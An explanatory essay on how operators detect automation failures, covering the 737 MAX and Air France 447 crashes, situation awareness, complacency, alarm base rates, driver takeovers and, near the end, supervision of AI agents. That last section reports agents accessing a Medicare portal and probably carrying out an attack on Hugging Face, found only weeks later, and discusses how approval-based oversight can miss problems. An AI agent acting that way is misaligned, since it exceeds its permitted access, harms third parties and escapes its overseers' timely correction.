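Barshi and colleagues stress that the confusion began before MCAS activated. The crew had a stall warning in an aircraft that was climbing normally, and several alerts that did not show which side's instruments were wrong. On the 737, the pilots have to work that out between them. The captain asked for the unreliable airspeed checklist, a sensible response to what he could see, but there is no evidence that the crew completed it.

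The Lion Air pilots did not know that MCAS existed. Because their mental models did not include it, they couldn't connect the nose-down push with retracting the flaps, even though extending the flaps had briefly stopped the push. They also had false information from the sensor, so this accident involved both of Mauro's causes.

One design decision would have made MCAS hard to predict even for a pilot who knew about it. If the autopilot wrongly pushes the nose down, the pilot can normally pull back on the control column, which triggers a switch at its base that stops the electric trim motor. But Boeing designed MCAS to act while the pilot was pulling back, so the switch does not work while MCAS is active. The same pull can therefore stop the stabiliser or have no effect on it, depending on which system is moving it, and the pilot may be unable to tell which. Barshi and colleagues call this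 *apparent non-determinism*, because the behaviour follows fixed rules but looks arbitrary to the pilot.

The captain kept the aircraft flying by undoing each activation with the trim switch on his control column. He never mentioned this on the voice recording, and Barshi and colleagues suggest that he may not have been fully aware of it. The aircraft seemed to be under control when he handed it over to the first officer, who did not trim enough against the next activations. The aircraft dived into the sea.

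Woods and Sarter had described the same problem with the roles of person and machine reversed. Automation can hide a growing problem, such as ice on one wing, by compensating for it without alerting the crew. When the automation reaches its limit, it leaves the crew unprepared and with an aircraft that is already hard to control.

Switching off the electric trim stops every automatic command to the stabiliser, so the pilots could stop MCAS without diagnosing it. But they first had to recognise the stabiliser as the urgent problem while the stall warning and airspeed alerts drew their attention to other problems. After the first accident, the Ethiopian crew had supposedly learned about MCAS and how to disable it, but that knowledge was evidently not enough by itself to prevent their crash.

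Boeing and the FAA had assumed that pilots would do better. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which took part in both investigations, examined this assumption in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). It found that the accident pilots' responses did not match the assumptions in Boeing's hazard assessments about how pilots would recognise and respond to unintended MCAS operation. FAA guidance allowed such assumptions without giving clear directions on how to account for several alerts at once. In AIN's *Test Assumptions Faulty During 737 Max Design, Says NTSB* (2019), the board's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, describes a gap between the assumptions used to certify the aircraft and what the crews did.

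Like the certification of insulin pumps, the MAX's hazard assessments relied on a model of a person, in this case a pilot who recognised one fault and applied the right procedure. Aerospace America quotes the NTSB's conclusion that the combination of alerts did not prompt the pilots to carry out the correct procedure immediately. Woods and Sarter's *escalation principle* suggests why this was predictable. As trouble grows, people have more to monitor, discuss and work out, so a confusing system takes up the most attention when its operators are already busy with the problem.

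### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris when ice blocked the probes that measured its airspeed. Without reliable speed readings, the autopilot disconnected and the flight controls lost some of their usual protections. The pilot at the controls pulled the nose up, the aircraft stalled, and it fell into the Atlantic a few minutes later, killing all 228 people on board.

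Bad sensor data started the trouble in both the Air France and Lion Air crashes. On the Lion Air flight, MCAS kept acting without alerting the pilots. On the Air France flight, the autopilot disconnected with an alert, so the crew knew at once that they had control. French investigators concluded that the crew never understood that the aircraft had stalled.

The Lion Air captain's control column gave a false stall warning. The Airbus's warning was genuine, but it stopped when the measured speed fell so low that the computers rejected the angle-of-attack data as invalid. Lowering the nose, which was the right response, could then bring the warning back. A pilot who judged each action by whether it silenced the alarm would have learned not to lower the nose.

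An announced handover therefore lets the operator detect that the automation has stopped, but not necessarily why it stopped or what state the plant is in. A patient whose insulin pump alarm reads "automatic mode off" faces the same uncertainty, and the insulin that the controller has already delivered remains in their body.

Many pilots consider such handovers difficult. AIN's *Pilots Speak Out on Automation in EASA Survey* (2013) describes a European Aviation Safety Agency survey with 151 respondents. Of these, 72 percent agreed that it is hard to regain control when the automation reaches its limits before disconnecting, and 68 percent said the tasks that follow could be beyond the pilots' capabilities. The survey collected opinions and did not measure how well pilots cope. Handovers are not always necessary. In Trippe and Mauro's reports, crews used some automation to recover from 55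 percent of the surprises for which the level of automation was known.

### Do labels explain accidents?

After an accident, people often say that the crew was complacent or had lost situation awareness (their perception and understanding of what was happening and what would happen next). In *Human factors and folk models* (2004), Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel argued that such labels are substitutes for explanations. An investigator who infers that a crew lost awareness from the fact that they flew into a mountain cannot then use the loss of awareness to explain why they did so. Dekker and Hollnagel also objected that such claims are almost impossible to prove wrong and that researchers apply the terms too widely.

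*Perspectives on Human Error* observes that people tend to stop searching for causes once they find an individual whose performance they can call unreliable. Woods and Sarter heard designers blame accidents on "erratic" pilots and insist that the equipment had performed as designed. Yet researchers can use a term like "lack of mode awareness" and still treat it as the start of an inquiry. In *Team play with a powerful and independent agent*, Sarter and Woods (2000) describe a lack of mode awareness as a symptom, not simply as a problem with the pilot.

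Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens replied in 2008 that situation awareness, mental workload and trust in automation are scientific concepts supported by a large body of experiments. They argued that researchers can measure each one through behaviour, physical signs or ratings, separately from how well the person performs the task. In their view, the concepts can therefore support predictions that could be proved false.

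This reply works well for experiments, where a researcher can pause a simulator, ask a pilot for the aircraft's altitude before anything has gone wrong, and check whether pilots who didn't know it make more mistakes later. It works less well for accidents, because usually nobody took such a measurement. Barshi and colleagues interpret the Lion Air first officer's trouble finding a checklist as a likely symptom of stress and narrowed attention, which is plausible, but nobody can now test it. Their account of the column switch is a better explanation because an engineer can confirm it on another aircraft and change the design.

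De Boer and Dekker used the Dutch survey to try to settle part of the argument. They compared a model by Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, which emphasises complacency and biased attention, with one by Amy Rankin and colleagues, in which pilots keep revising their understanding to fit what they see. If the complacency model was right, they expected surprises to sharply reduce trust, alerts or colleagues to reveal most surprises, and pilots to often blame their own excessive trust. Instead, 59 percent of pilots said their trust had not changed, and most had discovered the surprise themselves. De Boer and Dekker conclude that the data support Rankin's model.

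That conclusion is too strong. The question about exclaiming "What is it doing now?" favoured surprises that pilots discovered themselves. The figures for causes are also hard to compare, because they may be percentages of different totals. De Boer and Dekker report that too much trust or complacency accounted for 12 percent and a lack of knowledge about aircraft systems for 19 percent. Thirty-eight pilots named too much trust, which is 12 percent of the 315 causes given but 21 percent of the 180 surprises. If the 19 percent is a share of surprises, as the largest figure in the same list is, then pilots blamed too much trust slightly more often than a lack of knowledge.

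Pilots named system malfunction in 63 percent of surprises, more often than anything else. De Boer and Dekker interpret most of these answers as faulty mental models, on the grounds that aircraft systems seldom fail. They may be right, since Trippe and Mauro traced only 24 percent of surprises to the automation or another aircraft system. But De Boer and Dekker's survey did not test what the pilots understood. Dekker and Hollnagel objected to using "complacency" as a label in place of an explanation, and "faulty mental model" is used the same way here.

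A label that sounds sympathetic to the operator explains no more than one that blames the operator. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) goes further in the operator's defence, arguing that human variability is an asset that most safety measures depend on. The Lion Air captain's improvised trimming supports this, as it countered 21 activations of a system he had never heard of, but it also hid the problem from the only other person who could have helped.

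## Why operators miss faults they could recognise

A patient who knows that pump tubes can kink will still miss readings that suggest a kink if they haven't looked at the screen since going to bed. A patient who does look can also miss the fault, by seeing a high number without asking what it means. Researchers have studied both kinds of miss mainly in pilots, drivers and plant operators, because experimenters can make a simulator fail and see who reacts.

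### Three levels of situation awareness

Mica Endsley, a human factors engineer, divides *situation awareness* into three levels. Level 1 is perceiving the relevant facts, Level 2 is understanding what they mean, and Level 3 is projecting what will happen next. A patient who reads 250 mg/dL on the screen has reached Level 1. The patient reaches Level 2 by recognising that this is too high given the insulin in the log, and Level 3 by expecting it to stay high until someone replaces the tube.

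Endsley used these levels to classify errors in aviation accidents from 1989 to 1992. *Nothing Can Go Wrong* (Gawron, 2019) reproduces the results for 14 accidents, and about two-thirds of the errors are at Level 1. Jones and Endsley later classified 143 incident reports the same way. The most common error was failing to monitor information, and the most common reason was distraction by another task. However, the analysts knew how each event had ended, which makes it easy to find something the crew should have seen.

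Endsley's method avoids this problem. The experimenter stops a simulator without warning, blanks the displays and asks the operator about the situation at that moment. The questions might cover the aircraft's altitude, whether it is on its planned path and where it will be in a minute, so each level gets its own score. The correct answers come from the simulator, and neither the operator nor the experimenter knows yet how the flight will end.

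Freezing a simulator to ask people questions could itself change how they perform. *Measurement of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems* (Endsley) reports two studies in which the interruptions did not disrupt normal performance. But pilots who expect questions may still watch the displays more closely, even if they fly no differently. *Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness* (Mumaw and Billman) warns that questions outside the normal job give pilots an incentive to monitor the displays just to answer them. Other researchers use ratings or interviews instead. *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing* (Green, Armstrong and Mantua, 2023) points out that no single standard measure exists, so two studies that both report "situation awareness" may have measured different things.

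Nine years before Dekker and Hollnagel made the charge of circularity, Flach (1995) warned in *Situation Awareness* that researchers could end up presenting awareness as the cause of itself. Flach accepted the term as a description that prompts a search for causes. Endsley (2015) replied in *Situation Awareness Misconceptions and Misunderstandings* that criticisms of her model rest on misunderstandings of it. Her measurement method is a better defence against the charge of circularity than her model because, as Parasuraman and colleagues argued, researchers can take the score before anything goes wrong.

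### The ironies of automation

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains why automating most of a job can leave a person with the part they do worst. Designers often automate because they consider people unreliable, but their own errors can be a major source of operating problems. Operators also keep the tasks that designers could not work out how to automate, often with little support.

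Operators of an automated plant have to monitor the controller and take over when it fails. The company installed the controller because it does the job better than a person, yet it asks a person to check that the controller is doing the job properly. Both tasks need skill and up-to-date knowledge of the plant, which operators used to get from controlling it. *The ironies of human factors* says that monitoring takes skill because unskilled supervisors wouldn't know what they were looking at or looking for.

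Bainbridge also recognised that a controller can hide a failure by compensating for it, as an insulin pump can when its tube is partly blocked. An alarm, rather than the operator, could monitor the hidden trend, but then someone has to notice if the alarm stops working.

Pump users are in a slightly better position than Bainbridge's plant operators because announcing meals several times a day keeps them practising part of the job. If a future system needs no announcements, its users will lose that practice but will still have to dose by syringe when the pump fails.

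### Out of the loop

People who have been supervising automation are slower or less able to control the system themselves when the automation fails, which researchers call the *out-of-the-loop problem*. Kaber and Endsley, whose work Gawron reviews, list four consequences: declining vigilance, too much trust in the computer, loss of situation awareness and loss of manual skill. The list mixes causes and effects, since declining vigilance might cause an operator to lose situation awareness.

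Endsley and Kiris (1995) looked for the cause by having people make navigation decisions for a car journey with an *expert system*, a program that recommends decisions from stored rules. The experiment had five levels of control, from participants making every decision unaided to the program making them all. The program then failed and participants had to decide for themselves. Low situation awareness was associated with slower decisions after the failure, and the level of control strongly affected how much awareness people lost.

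The loss was mainly at Level 2. Participants could still report basic facts, but those who had relied more on the program understood them less well. Endsley and Kiris therefore thought the most likely cause was a shift from active to passive processing. Many people have experienced this when they followed a satellite navigation system through a city and then could not retrace the route, although they had seen every street. The experiment used a short laboratory task, so it provides little evidence about the loss of skill over months or years.

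### Pilots who looked at the wrong mode

An eye tracker records where a person looks, which helps to separate not looking from not understanding. Nadine Sarter, Randall Mumaw and Christopher Wickens used one with 20 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. The ten captains and ten first officers, from two US airlines, flew for an hour from San Francisco to Los Angeles (Mumaw, 2000, *What's it doing now*). The experimenters introduced events to test the pilots' monitoring, including artificial changes to the letters that show the automation's mode.

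In one event, the experimenters put the aircraft in an altitude-holding mode during cruise, so it would not start descending at the planned point. Four of the 20 pilots made sure that the correct mode was active before then. Mumaw and Billman report that nine of the other 16 looked at the indication of the wrong mode and did nothing about it. When the aircraft failed to descend, many of the pilots were surprised and could not explain why it hadn't.

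So looking at the display more often would not by itself have helped at least nine of the 16 pilots. Those pilots either didn't take in which mode was displayed or didn't know what it would do. Eye tracking cannot show which, and only the second is a gap in the mental model. The researchers therefore also tested the pilots' knowledge of the modes. They concluded that gaps in this knowledge contributed to the misses, as did displays that made the automation's behaviour hard to follow. They also found that pilots watched basic flight information, such as speed and altitude, much more than the mode display.

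Sarter notes elsewhere that pilots are especially likely to miss changes they did not command. An article from the Flight Safety Foundation (2008) cites Boeing research in which pilots missed 30 to 40 percent of mode changes, even though a green box appears briefly around each new mode. A missed change is often harmless because the new mode is usually the one the pilot expected. The figure therefore overstates how often pilots miss something they need to know.

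Looking at a display also doesn't guarantee attention to it. Mumaw and Billman cite the Spanair 5022 accident, in which a visual check failed to reveal wrongly set flaps. They also describe pilots who kept pushing the nose down while a "terrain, terrain" warning sounded, in some cases for as long as ten seconds. The pilots were probably disoriented, and an eye tracker would not have shown that they had stopped taking in the warning.

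### Vigilance, complacency and automation bias

People supervising a machine may miss a fault because they are tired of watching, because they trust the machine and watch it too little, or because they accept its answer over better evidence. Researchers have separate terms and experiments for each cause.

A *vigilance decrement* is a decline in detection as someone keeps watching. In Norman Mackworth's classic experiment, published in 1948, participants spent two hours watching a pointer move around a blank clock face in equal steps, and had to report when it occasionally jumped twice the usual distance. They missed about 16 percent of the double jumps in the first half hour and about 26 percent in the second, with little change after that. The task involved no automation, so trust in automation cannot explain the decline. Mumaw and Billman say that a vigilance decrement can appear within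 15 minutes.

Watching for rare events is hard work, and people take mental breaks from it. Casner and Schooler found that airline pilots' minds sometimes wandered when they should have been monitoring, but that pilots could suppress this when they expected a short, important period. A pump user can't prepare in this way because a tube can fail at any hour. But few patients watch a glucose trace continuously, so Mackworth's result applies less to them than to radar operators. For someone who glances at a screen several times a day, how often they look and what they do with the reading matter more.

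*Complacency* is monitoring too little because the automation seems reliable. In a 1993 experiment by Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh, participants did two tasks by hand while automation monitored simulated engine gauges and sometimes missed a problem. Participants caught about a third of the missed problems when the automation's reliability stayed constant, compared with about four-fifths when it kept changing. The gauges were equally easy to read in both conditions, but participants had a reason to focus on their other tasks when the automation was predictable.

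Some operators may be more likely to miss faults than others. Gawron describes a 2001 experiment by Prinzel and colleagues in which 40 students monitored an automated system for failures while tracking a target and managing fuel by hand. Students who scored high on a questionnaire about trust in automation did worse at monitoring and at the manual tracking task, so the questionnaire may partly measure general inattention. Its scores also correlated at 0.71 with scores for everyday lapses such as failing to notice road signs, which supports that interpretation.

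*Automation bias* means using the machine's output in place of looking for evidence. Stein (2026), in *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*, describes two kinds of error it produces. An operator makes an *error of omission* by failing to act because the automation gave no prompt, and an *error of commission* by following a wrong prompt despite evidence against it. In an experiment that Stein cites, hospital residents interpreted electrocardiograms correctly 57 percent of the time without a computer aid, but interpreted the same electrocardiograms correctly only 48 percent of the time with an aid that researchers had deliberately made inaccurate.

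Pilots make errors of commission too. In a simulator study, some pilots shut down an engine because of a false automated alert, although they had earlier said they would not. Gawron also describes an experiment by Victor Riley in which a third of the pilots kept using an automated aid the whole time it was failing.

An aid that causes such errors can still be worth having. In a randomised study of clinicians in 13 US states, accurate advice from an AI model raised diagnostic accuracy by 2.9 to 4.4 percentage points, and systematically biased advice lowered it by 11.3 points. If clinicians reacted the same way to a mixture of the two, the aid would improve average accuracy as long as less than about a fifth of its advice was biased. Even then, it would lead clinicians to get some cases wrong that they would have got right alone, and those cases are likely to be concentrated where the aid is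 weakest.

The three conditions can produce the same missed fault, though in only one of them does the operator see the evidence and discount it. A kinked tube will stay in place if the patient sleeps through rising glucose, has stopped checking the screen after a good month, or reads 280 mg/dL but trusts the pump's "delivering normally" message.

### More automation and harder recovery

If supervision makes people passive, more automation should help while it works but make failures harder to handle. Linda Onnasch and colleagues found roughly this pattern when they combined 18 experiments in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (2014). As automation did more, routine performance improved and workload fell, but performance after a failure got worse. Researchers call this the *lumberjack effect*, because taller trees fall harder. The harm was greatest when automation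 chose or carried out actions as well as presenting and analysing information.

The effect of automation also depends on which part of the task it takes over. Endsley and Kaber (1999), in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, divided a control task into monitoring, generating options, selecting one and carrying it out. Thirty participants shared these steps with a computer in different ways, and the automation sometimes failed. Automating the last step helped most in normal operation, but participants recovered worse from failures when that step had been automated. When the computer selected the option, participants had higher situation awareness and lower workload. This suggests that automation does not always reduce awareness, since relieving someone of one decision can leave them more time to follow the situation.

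Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning challenged the lumberjack effect in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020). Most earlier experiments had tested students or other novices on simplified tasks. Jamieson and Skraaning studied licensed nuclear power plant operators in realistic simulators and did not find the predicted tradeoff. Professional crews have years of training and procedures for failures, and they check one another's work, so they may not become passive as easily as a student working alone.

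Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied that the study was not a proper test of the effect. The predicted tradeoff depends on operators coming to rely on automation that then fails. If more automation brought no clear benefit in routine work, operators may never have come to rely on it, and would have lost little when it failed. The reply weakens the nuclear result as a refutation, but it does not show that the laboratory result holds in control rooms, which is what control-room designers need to know.

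The evidence applies only indirectly to insulin pump users. Many have managed their diabetes for decades, so they are not novices, but they have no crew and no simulator training. The finding about choosing and carrying out actions is the most relevant, because an insulin pump does both.

### When most alarms are false

An alarm could relieve the operator of watching, but its usefulness depends heavily on how rare the fault is. Suppose a monitor checks for a blocked tube, and there is a blockage in 1 of every 1,000 checks. The monitor detects 95 percent of blockages and gives a false alarm in 1 percent of the checks without one. In 100,000 checks, the average results would be:

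| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blockage | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| No blockage | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,094 | 98,906 | 100,000 |

The chance that an alarm is real is 95/1,094, or about 9 percent. The same result comes from Bayes' theorem:

P(fault | alarm) = (0.001 × 0.95) / (0.001 × 0.95 + 0.999 × 0.01) ≈ 0.087

People often expect the chance of a fault after an alarm to be near 95 percent, because they confuse it with the chance of an alarm when there is a fault. For each check with a blockage there are 999 without one, so even a small false alarm rate among those 999 produces most of the alarms.

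With ten checks a day, the patient would get an alarm about every nine days, and 91 percent of alarms would be false. A patient who assumes an alarm is false would therefore usually be right, and each alarm they ignore without consequence gives them another reason to ignore the next one. But a patient who ignores every alarm would miss all 100 blockages in the table, instead of the 5 they would miss by checking them all.

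Whether an operator should respond to an alarm depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be, as well as how likely a fault is. Checking every alarm takes about 11.5 checks for each real blockage found, so it is worth doing if missing a blockage is more than 11.5 times as bad as making an unnecessary check. A blocked tube can lead to ketoacidosis, so this is easily true when a check means looking at the tube, and probably still true when it means replacing it. A pilot on final approach may reasonably ignore an alarm about a minor system, because checking it takes attention from the runway. Ignoring an alarm can therefore be the right decision given what the operator knows, even though some real faults will be missed as a result.

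If the monitor caught every blockage, the share of alarms that are real would rise only from 8.7 to 9.1 percent. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 1 percent to 0.1 percent would raise that share to 49 percent. Designers can usually lower the false-alarm rate by making the monitor less sensitive, but then it misses more faults.

The operator can also use other evidence to judge whether an alarm is right. Suppose the patient finds that the last correction did nothing, and this is ten times as likely with a blocked tube as without one. The chance of a blockage then rises from 9 to about 49 percent. The calculation works only if the failed correction is independent of the alarm. If the monitor raised the alarm because corrections were not working, the patient has counted the same evidence twice.

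False alarms also interfere with whatever else the operator is doing. In Colcombe's dissertation experiments on aids that warn of traffic conflicts, people whose aid gave false alarms at a higher rate tracked a target less accurately and did worse on a memory task. Sounds drew attention to the alarm quickly but took it away from the other task. A patient woken by three false alarms in a week may notice less the next day, besides trusting the alarm less.

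The table also shows why complacency is tempting. When the monitor is silent, the chance of a blockage is 5 in 98,906, or about 1 in 20,000. A patient can therefore reasonably relax about faults the monitor was built to detect. But its silence is not evidence that other faults are absent, such as the cartridge fault before anyone knew of it. Stein makes the same argument about AI aids for reviewing safety documents, whose users may come to treat the absence of a flag as evidence that nothing is wrong.

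### Drivers taking over

Drivers of automated cars face these limits with only seconds to act. With Level 2 automation, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver has to watch the road throughout and so must detect the system's failures. With Level 3, the car must detect that it is reaching its limits and ask the driver to take over.

Bo Zhang, Joost de Winter and colleagues (2019) combined 129 studies of takeovers and found that drivers took about 2.7 seconds on average to respond, during which a car at 70 mph travels about 85 metres. Most such experiments measure how quickly a driver responds to a request or an obvious hazard, and a prompt response doesn't mean that the driver has understood the traffic.

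When the car gives no warning, the driver first has to realise that it won't act. Trent Victor and colleagues (2018) tested this on a track, where 76 drivers supervised highly reliable automation for about half an hour. The car ahead then moved aside to reveal a stationary obstacle that the automation would not avoid. Twenty-one drivers hit the obstacle even though they were looking at it. Reminders to watch the road and hold the wheel did not prevent these crashes. The drivers appear to have expected the car to brake or steer. Like the nine pilots who looked at the wrong mode, they had the information but saw no reason to act on it.

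In 2025 the American Automobile Association (AAA) published tests of five cars with driver assistance in heavy Los Angeles traffic. Something went wrong about every three miles on average, and the evaluator had to intervene in most of these events. Hands-free systems had problems about every seven miles, and the others about every two. The evaluators were trained and looking for trouble, so the tests measure how often the cars needed help but not how well ordinary drivers would provide it.

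A driver who has to intervene every two miles is unlikely to forget that the system makes mistakes. With a better system, the driver has fewer reminders, and in the 1993 experiment steady reliability made people stop checking. Improving the car could therefore reduce the number of failures but increase the share that the driver misses. If failures become ten times rarer and drivers miss three times the share of them, the total number of missed failures still falls by 70 percent. The average driver is then safer, although each failure is more dangerous.

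### Supervising AI agents

An *AI agent* is a program in which a language model carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a computer's files. Its supervisor can approve each action in advance, which Hobbs and Li call being "in the loop", or let it work and interrupt when something looks wrong, which they call being "on the loop".

As users gain experience, they seem to move from approving each of an agent's actions to letting it act and interrupting when needed. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, analysed use of its programming agent. New users let the agent act without individual approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40 percent. But the experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent.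 Simple complacency should reduce both approvals and interruptions, so it doesn't seem to explain this pattern. Experienced users may supervise more efficiently, or they may give the agent harder work that goes wrong more often. The figures don't measure how many problems users missed.

Anthropic has also reported that users approve 93 percent of the agent's requests for permission. This figure doesn't show how carefully users review the requests. If harmful requests are rare, as real faults are in systems with alarms, a careful reviewer will approve nearly every request, and so will someone who clicks "yes" without reading. To tell the two apart, researchers would need to insert harmful requests and measure how often users approve them.

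Adding reviewers may help less than it seems. Stein cites an experiment in which teams were no better than individuals at responding to irregularities that the automation had failed to flag. People who felt personally accountable made fewer errors of both omission and commission. Having to follow a procedure was less effective. Stein acknowledges that there is still little direct evidence on AI-assisted review in nuclear regulation, so applying these results there is a forecast.

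Agents can also act when nobody is reviewing their actions as they happen, so a supervisor may learn of a problem long after it is over. OpenAI's agents accessed a portal of Medicare, the US public health insurance programme, in June 2026, and OpenAI learned of it in August. An attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, lasted from 11 to 13 July. On 20 July, a week after the attack ended, OpenAI determined that its own agents had probably carried it out.

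The first interval runs from the event until OpenAI learned of it, and the second runs until OpenAI identified its agents as the likely source. Hugging Face had disclosed the attack on 16 July, before OpenAI knew the cause. We can't tell from either interval whether OpenAI's staff lacked the signals, misread them or weren't looking. A driver who reacts three seconds late may still be able to brake, but the attack had been over for a week by the time OpenAI traced it to its agents.

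## Whether displays, explanations and training help operators detect more

OpenAI's staff might have needed better records, a better understanding of the agents or more time to watch them, depending on why they traced the attack so late. An insulin pump user can have the same needs, and each need has a different remedy.

| Remedy for a pump user | What it changes | What the user could still miss |
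|---|---|---|
| A sensor for insulin in the blood | Signals | A low reading the user doesn't understand or never looks at |
| A clearer display, or training | Mental model | A blockage that leaves the same readings as an illness |
| An alarm, or fewer other tasks | Attention | The cause of the alarm |

Experiments on displays, explanations and training often measure operators' understanding, trust and speed as well as detection. Operators can improve on the first three without detecting more errors.

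### Ecological interface design

A conventional control panel shows each sensor's reading separately, and the operator has to combine them mentally. *Ecological interface design*, which Kim Vicente and Jens Rasmussen introduced for industrial plants, displays the relations between the readings, including physical laws and safety limits. Designers first map the plant from its overall purpose down to its individual parts, and link each part to what it is for.

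If 10 litres of water a minute flow into a tank and 6 flow out, the volume should rise by 4 litres a minute. When a display draws this expected rise beside the measured one, a leak or a faulty sensor appears as a gap between the two lines. The operator can see this gap, called a residual, without calculating it.

A good display can't make up for missing measurements. Without a sensor on the outflow, the display has to use an assumed figure, and the expected line may be wrong. Reising and Sanderson tested the effect of missing instruments in a simulated pasteurising plant. With full instrumentation, people diagnosed failures best with an ecological display. With minimal instrumentation, they did slightly worse with it than with an ordinary diagram of pipes and instruments, though that difference was not statistically significant.

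Bijsterbosch (2015), in *Ecological Interface Design*, studied sensor failures in air traffic control. The display showed which speeds and headings would bring aircraft A within 5 nautical miles of aircraft B. Seen from A, the directions to avoid form a wedge around B, and half the angle of the wedge, θ, satisfies

sin θ = 5/d

where d is the distance between the aircraft in nautical miles. At 20 miles θ is about 14 degrees, and at 10 miles it is 30. The wedge applies to A's motion relative to B, so the display shifts it by B's velocity to let the controller read off A's own speed and heading. If a sensor reports B in the wrong place, the wedge is wrong too, and a dangerous heading can look safe.

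Sixteen people controlled simulated air traffic and judged advice from an automated aid. They detected sensor failures better when the display also showed the links between levels of the designer's map, especially in complex traffic. They also took longer to respond to the advice, which Bijsterbosch plausibly interprets as a sign that they were checking it. However, air traffic controllers often have little time to spare.

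*Integrated System Design* lists controlled experiments that favour ecological displays in fields from process control to neonatal intensive care. *Novel Interface Designs for Patient Monitoring Applications in Critical Care Medicine* describes a less favourable test of an ecological display for anaesthesia. Everyone using the traditional monitor identified a case of blood loss, but three people with the new display missed it. Eight participants stopped using the traditional monitor when they had the new display. The designers then interviewed anaesthetists and rearranged the display around the information that eye tracking showed people used most.

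### Displays of the automation's intentions

Ecological displays mainly show the plant, while *transparency* displays show what the automation is doing. A common scheme has three levels: the automation's goal, the reasons for its actions, and the predicted outcome. An autopilot display might read "holding 35,000 feet; will not descend at the planned point". With such a display, the nine pilots who looked at the wrong mode and did nothing would not have had to work out from a few letters what that mode would do.

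Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, tested such displays with students who chose one of two uncrewed vehicles for each mission. An automated aid recommended one and was right 80 percent of the time. The low-transparency display showed how the aid weighted fuel use, travel time and the risk of discovery. The high-transparency display also showed which vehicle the aid rated better on each measure and how it calculated the scores. When the aid did not account for a factor such as rain, that factor was missing from the graph, so a careful participant could spot the error.

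In the first experiment, with 73 participants, more transparency raised acceptance of correct advice from 88 to 92 percent. It did not significantly change how often people rejected wrong advice. The researchers also calculated *response bias*, a measure of how readily people agree whether or not the advice is right:

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

H is the share of correct advice accepted, F is the share of wrong advice accepted, and z converts each share to a position on a normal curve. A negative c means a tendency to agree with the advice. This tendency grew with more transparency, as c moved from −0.30 to −0.48.

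With the average values of H and c, the formula gives an F of about 28 percent at low transparency and 33 percent at high transparency. These figures are rough because averages of individual scores do not fit the formula exactly. In 50 missions with 10 wrong recommendations, people with high transparency would accept about 1.6 more correct recommendations and 0.5 more wrong ones, so their overall score would improve even though they caught no more errors.

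Tatasciore and colleagues then combined these results with those of a second experiment and four earlier ones. On average, more transparency increased trust, reduced workload, sped up correct decisions and helped people tell correct advice from wrong advice. That last improvement came from accepting more correct advice, and people did not get significantly better at rejecting wrong advice.

Letting people choose when to see the extra information did not help either. They asked for it on only 39 percent of missions in one experiment and 43 percent in the other. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024) found no gain in accuracy from adding confidence ratings to the aid's advice.

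Other laboratories have had better results. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, a systematic review, cites experiments in which transparency increased both correct acceptances and correct rejections, and one in which people responded faster to system upsets. Transparency can help people detect errors, but a designer can't infer that it has from higher trust or a better overall score.

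### A drone swarm as a design case

*Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (Agrawal and Cleland-Huang, 2021) describes a display for one person supervising several search drones. For example, when a drone detects mist and flies lower and slower, the display explains why. When students reviewed an early version, 83 percent could not understand or check all the events that happened at once.

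The revised display gave a detailed explanation only when a drone was unsure of its decision. This reduces clutter, but it leaves out detail when a drone is confidently wrong. Each of 78 crowd workers watched one of five recorded missions. When two events happened together, 64 percent of viewers understood both events with brief explanations and 48 percent with detailed ones. With only about 16 viewers per mission, that gap is two or three people.

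Seven people with drone experience watched all five missions. In the mission with brief explanations, one of the two drones reported mist that wasn't there. Six of the seven knew what both drones were doing, but only two noticed that one drone was wrong. In another mission, a drone mistook an object for a person, and five of the seven accepted that a person was there.

Agrawal and Cleland-Huang's study shows that people can follow what the automation is doing and still miss its mistake. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang conclude that explanations made automation bias worse, but their study can't show this because every mission included some form of explanation.

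### Explanations of AI answers and agents

*Confirmation bias* (2025) describes the difficulty of helping people judge an AI that is "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". Two recent studies separated cases where the AI was right from cases where it was wrong. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people checked factual claims that an AI assistant was unsure about. When they saw search results and the assistant's evidence, but not its verdict, their accuracy rose from 71.3 to 79.3 percent on claims the assistant got right. On claims it got wrong, their accuracy was 64.0 percent, compared with 61.5 percent without help, which was not a meaningful difference. Some other forms of help raised accuracy most when the assistant was right but lowered it most when the assistant was wrong, so they brought no overall gain.

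*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) used 122 difficult items, 76 of which the AI answered wrongly. Showing people the AI's leading answers helped them on the items it got right and made no meaningful difference on the rest. This pattern alone is weak evidence that people trusted the AI too much, since even a sensible person gains more from a right answer than from a wrong one. But people also adopted wrong AI answers more often than not. Splitting a question into smaller ones, without showing the AI's answers, did not produce the same imbalance between items the AI got right and items it got wrong.

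An AI agent is harder to check because its supervisor has to review many steps. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. In the first, participants used an agent to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 attempts ended with a wrong result, although participants could see every step in text and screenshots.

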